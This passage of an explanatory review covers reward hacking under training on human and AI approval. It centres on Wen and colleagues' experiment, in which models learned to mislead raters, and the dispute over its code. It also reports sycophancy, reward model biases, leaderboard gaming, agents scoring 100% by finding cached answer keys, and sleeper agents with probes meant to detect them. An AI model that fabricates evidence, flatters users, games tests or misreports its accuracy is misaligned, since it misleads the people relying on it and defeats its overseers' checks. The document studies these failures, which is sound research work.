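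*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues asked how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and used the gold scores to find the best N for each. The peak score grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold range of data. For their smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root did not fit.

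*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a training run in which the share of solutions that passed the training evaluator climbed to 86%. The share that passed a separate gold evaluator peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Before that, the model increasingly wrote honest solutions that satisfied the training evaluator but only partly met the gold evaluator's standard. A monitor for overt hacks would have raised an alarm about 60 steps after the best checkpoint.

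*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of reward hacking before a training run starts. It studies coding tasks with known loopholes in the automatic reward, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit one. Its simulator gives each prompt a probability of producing a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from earlier runs how each batch of answers shifts those probabilities. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner, so testing the starting model is a poor substitute for the simulation.

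The simulator learns from answers that a detector has sorted into hacks and honest attempts. For a model trained on human approval, the detector would have to identify convincing wrong answers, which the human judges failed to do.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without such labels. They added a known bias to an AI judge's scores, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and kept the original scores as a reference. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They then gave an AI agent only the training logs (prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores) and asked it to find when the exploitation began. It came within 16 steps in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. This is encouraging, but each run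 had a single planted bias with a recognisable surface feature, and well-argued wrong answers may leave no such pattern in a log.

### Where the correct answers come from

All these measures depend on the standard of correctness, which can itself be wrong. An answer key is cheap and quick to apply, but it usually covers only the final answer, so it passes a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge of their mathematics tasks. On two-choice questions, it also passes half of all guesses. Keys can also contain mistakes or leak. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running AI systems that rewrite their own prompts to score higher. In one case, a system deleted correct compliance rules to match a single corrupted label. In another, agents found cached answer keys in their working environment and scored 100%, when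 their true pass rate was 68%.

Hidden tests check what a program does instead of how it looks, and can be much more thorough than a rater with ten minutes. They still pass a program that fails only on inputs the tests don't cover. Automatic checks can also be too strict. Wahi's system failed contract extracts that shared fewer than half their words with the reference passage, including some that human readers considered correct.

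For open questions, researchers often rely on experts who have no time limit. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five untimed readers settled each answer. But experts can disagree, and the researchers in the Reddit project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Experts may also miss the same errors as the raters, which would make the measured gap too small. Because experts are expensive, developers are tempted to let a model do part of the work. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. If such a model shares a bias with the AI judge being tested, the results won't show it.

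Later outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a repair lasted, do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But they may arrive long after training has ended, and luck affects them. A single event cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. The outcome of advice can also be observed only if someone followed it, and people are more likely to follow advice that convinces them. Simulated outcomes, as in *RLHS*, avoid the wait but are only as accurate as the simulation.

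A steady error rate in the standard distorts comparisons between checkpoints less than one that changes during training. If training produces more programs with rare bugs, a test suite that misses those bugs will count the programs as correct. Correctness will then seem steady even as it falls, and researchers will record a true positive whenever a judge accepts one of these faulty programs.

### Comparisons that can mislead

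Reward scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and an average reward of 3 from one reward model may be no better than −2 from another. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and also adjusted their spread, before plotting them together. When raw rewards and approval share a chart, the choice of axes alone can determine whether they appear to diverge.

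The false positive rate can rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose a model gets 50 easy and 50 hard questions wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. If the model then learns to answer all the easy questions correctly and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 60%. Wen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the rate only on questions that both the untrained and the trained model got wrong. This makes the sample smaller and its questions harder than usual, and it leaves out any question that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

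On some tasks, a model can win more approval only by becoming more persuasive, because it lacks the information it needs to answer correctly. The passages in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a model that received only the opening of a passage would often have to guess, however long it trained. Its correctness would stay flat while approval rose, which is the same pattern that a harmful reward would produce. Researchers can check for missing information by training a second copy of the model directly on the answer key. If that copy improves on the held-out tasks, the model had enough information to improve, and something else must explain why correctness stayed flat under approval training.

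### Why developers cannot see when to stop

Without ground truth, developers can observe the approval rate but not the three quantities that determine it: correctness, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A model with a 75% approval rate could be right 50% of the time or 90% of the time. Asking the judge which accepted answers are wrong doesn't help, because a judge who knew an answer was wrong would have rejected it.

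The ordinary signs of training progress do not reveal the peak either. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for halting RLHF runs on a shared computing platform. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of those that were hacking the reward and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, since the loss flattens at a similar point in both. Stopping every run at a fixed stage saved the most computing but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs. A rule that used a separate evaluation signal stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. This rule works only if developers have an evaluation that training has not corrupted.

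Expert checks on a small sample of answers can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If a model is right about half the time and experts check a separate random sample at each checkpoint, they need about 4,800 answers per checkpoint before a two-point fall exceeds the 95% margin of error. Developers could instead use similar tasks with known answers to decide when to stop training, on the assumption that judges make the same mistakes on both. They can't apply one training method's stopping point to another by matching KL divergence from the starting policy, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from that policy than best-of-N does for the same gain. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on whether a method keeps its peak accuracy over many further steps than on a slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not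 know when accuracy had peaked.

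## The main experiment with human judges, and the dispute over it

Very few studies have trained a model on approval and then used paid raters and questions with known answers to measure whether people became easier to fool. In the best known, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval. They collected about 150 hours of human judgments on answers from before and after training. Raters accepted many more wrong answers after training, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. Another team later found problems in the training code that make the cause of this change much less clear.

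### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The researchers kept two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles that the model had to solve in Python.

The reading model was Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The programming model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B. Wen and colleagues first trained the reading model to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments, and the programming model to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained both with PPO, using 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

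The researchers ran the reading experiment twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts, without a time limit, for a 2024 study of debate. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used the two-test reward.

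### The raters, their time and their pay

The researchers hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. After ten practice items, the researchers dropped ten readers for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also hired 20 programmers, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and dropped ten for submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's or writing careless tests. The screening removed some of the people who were easiest to fool, so it probably didn't inflate the results.

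Readers had three minutes per question. They could see the whole passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it, so they had to search for the relevant parts. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the answer was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. A programmer earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right with 75% confidence, $2 for being unsure or for being wrong with 75% confidence, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. A programmer who thought a program equally likely to work or fail would expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty but only $2 by saying they were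 unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. Correct rejections and correct acceptances paid the same, so the pay gave raters no reason to favour approval.

### More approval and more mistakes

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
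| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result as a case study.

If correctness is treated as constant, the first two rows show that nearly all of the net gain in approval came from programs that didn't work. For every 100 programs, raters approved about 14 more than before and made about 14 more mistakes. With the task-specific reading reward, readers' mistakes rose much more than their approval, which means that for every 100 answers, they accepted about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer correct ones. Their final error rate was higher than a coin toss would have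 given, partly because the scoring counted an "unsure" verdict on a correct answer as a mistake.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On a reading question with two options, this means both versions argued for the same wrong answer, so the rise must come from the arguments. But only about 100 of the 250 questions in each setup qualify for this comparison. With one verdict per answer, chance alone would give each rise a margin of error of about 13 points. All three rises exceed that, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

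Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters could have produced the result. They found that most raters' error rates rose, with p-values of 0.003 for both reading setups and 0.049 for programming. The programming figure is just under the usual 0.05 threshold and comes from ten people. Reduced effort doesn't explain the mistakes either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

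### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but the trained version's looked more authoritative. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with precise economic figures that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the figures as a reason.

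The trained model could also mislead raters with genuine quotations. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both the trained and untrained models wrongly chose aliens. One rater noticed that the untrained model's quotation didn't support this answer, but thought the trained model had supplied the needed evidence. Checking that the quotation was genuine wouldn't have exposed the error, because the problem was what the model left out.

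The untrained model often contradicted itself, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. Training made its arguments more consistent. This makes arguments for correct answers more useful, but it also removes the contradictions that would have alerted raters to wrong answers.

In the programming task, wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model often passed all three to five of the rater's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, against 58.3% for the untrained model's. But the mistake in the untrained model's program was easy to find because the main check was in a separate function. The trained model's program used nested loops that were harder to check by reading, so the rater had to rely on their own tests, which the program passed.

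Across the sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the errors that the programmers rating them tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In a puzzle about giving change to a cinema queue, the untrained model's program obviously made this mistake, while the trained model's program avoided it but was still wrong.

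### A control trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness itself, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

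The researchers concluded that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the training reward was flawed. The programming result supports this fairly well, because both rewards were based on the same kind of test and differed only in the number of tests. In the reading task, the control changed more than the accuracy of the reward. It scored only the chosen answer, so the models had no direct incentive to improve their arguments, and raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". To isolate the effect of inaccurate judgment, the control would also have needed to reward good arguments, as judged by an evaluator who knew the right answer.

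### Unintended and induced sophistry

Earlier researchers had produced misleading models, but usually on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that write vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues designed exploitable rewards. In the part of their sycophancy study with human subjects, Sharma and colleagues used a model they had told to deceive people. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry and distinguish it from unintended sophistry, which must arise from ordinary rewards, training data and prompts.

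The difference matters for testing safeguards, because a detector that works on a model deliberately built to mislead may fail on one that learned to mislead by accident. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built such a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI. On sleeper agents, their probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, where guessing would score 50%.

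Wen and colleagues trained a stronger version of the probe and kept the best result from a search over settings and layers. It still did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model. They took this to suggest that unintended sophistry may differ in kind from induced sophistry. A sleeper agent's trigger puts it into a distinct mode, which could be easy to detect, while a model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no such mode. But the probe may also have missed a signal that was there.

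### What the critics found in the training code

The dispute centred on whether the sophistry was unintended. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article for the blog-post track of ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object to treating this experiment as evidence about standard training on annotators' judgments. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

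Another group had planned to extend the work of Wen and colleagues to AI feedback and began by rerunning the reading experiment with the general reward. As in the original, reward rose during training while correctness fell slightly. But in several runs, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

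A model that always gives the same letter gets about half of two-choice questions right if the correct letters are evenly mixed. Its accuracy can't rise while it does this, even if its arguments improve. The policy started out giving one letter 88.5% of the time, which also made the problem harder to fix because training had few answers with the other letter to reinforce.

Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model, although Llama 2 could have taken 4,096. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to settle the question. GPT-4o could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full stories, so its classifications are probably a reasonable guide. On most questions, Llama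 2 therefore had to guess and could raise its reward only by defending the guess well.

The reward models had even less information. During training of the policy, they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so they had no way to tell an invented quotation from a real one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story, so it had little to learn from except how convincing the arguments sounded. The published paper mentions neither limitation.

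This also weakens the control, in which rewarding correct answers raised correctness. That result suggests the reading model could learn something useful from its training questions. But the answer key drew on the whole story, while the reward models were given none of it, so the control can't show the effect of training with an informed but fallible evaluator.

### Rerunning the experiment with the whole story

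Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switching to Llama-3.1-8B because it had room for longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt, which now marked quotations as verified or unverified. With these changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72% as reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

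Another run kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and again hid them from the reward model. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, so access to the story mattered a great deal. In the original experiment, correctness had fallen as reward rose, but in this run it did not. This result contradicts the critics' summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts must also have contributed. The critics lacked the computing budget to test these separately, since each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

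A second difficulty is that, in this comparison, Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if correctness falls while reward rises. The worrying result in the human study was that approval rose while correctness stayed nearly flat. A model whose correctness stayed near 50% could pass their test and still become better at defending wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the wrong answers that their improved model still gave to 28% of questions. If readers accepted more of those than of the untrained model's wrong answers, training would have raised both correctness and sophistry. Their argument that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people is plausible, but a rise in average correctness doesn't rule out exploitation on the questions the model still gets wrong.

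The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated about 30% of them (the critics' summary says 35%), and limited the model's programs to the same length. A tight length limit rewards compact code, which may explain some of the loss of readability. A model given only part of a problem may also add complicated branches to cover cases it has to guess. But most descriptions were complete, and length limits don't obviously explain why wrong programs became better at passing simple tests, which the training rewarded. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result, but they did not retrain the programming model to check.

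### The original team's reply

The original team replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They described their trained models as model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. They had not prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive anyone, and had not explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that training with an exploitable reward does not mean the exploitation is intended, since human preference models and automatic metrics can be exploited too. They also argued that the flaws in their rewards differed enough from the weaknesses of real raters that the models' success at fooling people still counts as unintended.

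They pointed out that truncation is common in popular training software, including the library they had used. They said the largest AI companies have the resources to train on long texts, but many others don't. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and they cited earlier debate studies in which judges couldn't read the full text either.

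That last comparison is weak. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story, and in some conditions they heard two sides. The reward model had neither. The raters in the experiment had only three minutes, but they could look up a claim in the passage and so catch some invented quotations. The reward model couldn't do this reliably because it had no access to the text.

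The point about intentions is stronger. By Wen and colleagues' definition, unintended sophistry has to come from ordinary practice. Cutting most of the evidence from a reading task isn't ordinary practice for anyone who wants the model to answer correctly, even if the software makes it easy. Still, the team did not set out to make models that invent evidence, and a company could make the same mistakes by accident. The team replied that intentionality is a spectrum, and the reading experiment falls somewhere between a sleeper agent and a normal training run. The programming experiment is closer to normal, but its reward was also artificial, because the researchers chose the two-test rule after watching how raters worked.

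Readers of the paper had no way to know this. It described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", and later researchers accepted that description. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, presents the experiment as a "real-world demonstration" of what a misspecified reward can do.

### Did these outputs mislead these people?

The faults in the code affect how the models learned to write as they did, but they don't change what happened when people read the answers. Raters didn't know which version had written each answer, and an answer key or test suite determined which answers were correct. Regardless of what the model could see, readers accepted its wrong answers more often after training, even though the passage that refuted them was on the screen.

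The finding covers a narrow set of conditions. Three minutes is very little time for a long passage, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability. The untrained models contradicted themselves and cited irrelevant evidence, so there was a lot of room for wrong answers to become more convincing. The rise might be smaller if training started from a fluent modern model, whose wrong answers would already be coherent.

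### Does ordinary RLHF cause it?

The reading experiment is poor evidence for this broader claim, and the programming experiment is moderate evidence. A direct test would give the policy and the reward model the full context, train on ordinary human preferences, and measure people's false positive rate before and after training. No such replication appears to have been published by December 2026, though some later experiments that don't repeat the original help to separate the explanations.

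*RLHS* reports the closest study with human subjects, which used a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer could not. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers whose ratings trained the assistant. The researchers then recruited 200 people through the study platform Prolific and had them shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. One version had learned from ratings that simulated customers gave immediately, and the other from ratings they gave after seeing part of the outcome.

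The two assistants received almost the same ratings for immediate satisfaction, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the average rating dropped to 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate approval, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64% for the assistant trained on immediate approval and 23% for the other. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate approval would have done better on average by buying nothing. The comparison shows that the timing of feedback matters, but it doesn't measure how much people's judgment changed from before training to after, because both assistants had already been trained.

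Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the same family of shopping assistants and tested whether a model makes false claims only when it lacks the facts, which matters for the dispute. They told the assistant whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, and an AI judge classified its reply. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the feature was unknown, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Missing information made the problem worse, but the assistant also made false claims when given the truth. They also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

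So a policy can learn to mislead without having its input cut. However, the simulated customers who supplied the reward couldn't see the product features when they rated the assistant, just as Wen and colleagues' reward models couldn't see the story, so neither could check the claims they rewarded. These results fit the theory that policies learn to mislead raters who see only part of the work better than the idea that training on any human approval is enough to teach it.

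Experiments with AI judges suggest that an evaluator can also fail when it has everything it needs to judge correctly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model against three AI judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, with no change in the model's true accuracy. Another judge, not used in training, also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. The judges could often have done better, since one of them accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's.

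*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) adds a control that helps rule out the possibility that the policy couldn't learn. On arithmetic problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear gain in accuracy when an AI judge supplied the reward, but gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on whether its answers were actually correct. The judge's reward was therefore responsible for the missing improvement. A policy a third that size made no detectable gain with either reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge. In one answer that the judge accepted, the larger policy gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A person would probably have caught that mistake, which is one reason these results can't replace the missing human study.

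## What raters reward and which errors they miss

Researchers look for weaknesses in raters' judgment that training on approval can exploit. They study preference data, which records the answers people chose, and run experiments where people check answers already known to be right or wrong. The experiments are easier to interpret, because preference data doesn't show whether someone who chose a wrong answer missed the mistake or noticed it and liked the answer for another reason.

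### Agreement with the user

The best-known early analysis of what raters reward comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict which answer the raters had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

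No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared three answers: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

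Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a sycophantic answer to a user's misconception and a correction with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those who chose the sycophantic answer were probably not swayed by flattery, since the misconceptions weren't their own, and many were probably just convinced. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096, so crowdworkers would probably choose ordinary sycophantic answers less often.

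Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, made an earlier Claude model less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But over the course of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated more of those mistakes, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they said they liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

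In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. Choosing a truthful answer whenever one was available would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

### How reward models differ from the people they learn from

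In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models exaggerate people's tastes. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the added features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

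The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. Annotators had chosen an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, but the rewritten answers had the jargon without any extra expertise, and people disliked them. A reward model that has learned to score jargon itself highly can't tell these two cases apart.

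With flattery, by contrast, the reward models favoured it about as often as people did, but AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing annotators with an AI judge could therefore make this bias worse. Written principles may not prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could correct this by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviour, because their reward model scored each behaviour separately.

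*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often five reward models prefer the right answer at first but switch when a user suggests a wrong one. The rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the reward model and the questions. Removing an internal signal associated with agreement lowered 17 of the 20 rates but raised one from 75.6% to 88.7%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can also shift optimization pressure to others. If developers stop rewarding length, for example, the model being trained may earn more reward by sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

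### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, even though the study counted only the errors that crowdworkers had noticed.

The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

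| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers' judgments are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither problem easily explains why crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the researchers found more.

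Assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This is only weak evidence about RLHF, because the models differed in many other ways.

People's preferences about style can be very slight. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose the text with more of the words that human feedback seems to promote in 52.4% of cases. Even a preference this small can matter, because Shapira and colleagues showed that training amplifies a consistent bias in the reward.

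### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, uses its visitors' votes to rank models. In 2024 its operators began correcting for style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes the correction as adding length and markdown formatting, such as headers and bold text, to the ranking model. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

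where θ is a model's strength, $s$ measures the style of its answer, and γ is the estimated effect of that style on votes. If voters favour long answers, γ absorbs some of the advantage that a wordy model would otherwise gain in θ. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that controlling for length substantially reorders the rankings.

The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer may win by including something useful. *What Wins a Vote?*, which analyses a French arena called Compar:IA, finds that formatting, length and language have overlapping associations with votes, so it is hard to attribute votes to any one of them. The correction also has no term for accuracy, so a short, plainly formatted wrong answer that convinces voters still raises a model's score.

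Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters valued accuracy more than any other attribute in the analysis, although how much they valued it varied widely. This is evidence against the idea that votes mainly reward style. But an AI judge scored the accuracy, so any error that fooled both the judge and the voter counted as accurate. They also assumed that a less accurate answer is never more attractive, all else equal, so they couldn't detect a preference for particular falsehoods.

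Arena voters don't always prefer the same things as paid annotators. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that Arena votes showed no clear preference for politeness, while two other sets of human feedback did. A model tuned for one group may therefore appeal less to another.

Two disputes in 2025 concerned developers who optimized for these votes. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April, it advertised an Arena score that would have put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was wordier and used more emoji than the model people could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena's operators tested it. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

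Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-N selection with human voters as the judge. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would exceed their true strength by about two standard errors on average. The paper also found that training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark. Arena's operators replied that any developer could test several variants, and that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored that benchmark. Both disputes show how much developers can gain by optimizing for votes, but neither shows that voters accepted more false statements.

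### Checking answers from a model that is usually right

Someone who checks a model's answers can use its reputation as well as the answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the two-option questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

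In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

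Every participant received one question the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both. Contradictions may become a less useful warning as models improve. Wen and colleagues' reading model contradicted itself less after training, even when arguing for a wrong answer.

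The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and argument first, and half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. People with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. The poor quality of the list may explain why it didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

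After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, both right and wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase for wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. A participant might confirm a few true statements in the model's argument and take them as support for its conclusion.

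Alternatively, the web may have been misleading on those questions. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, so the model's answer did not clearly help or harm overall accuracy. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to determine how much seeing the answer first affected the research.

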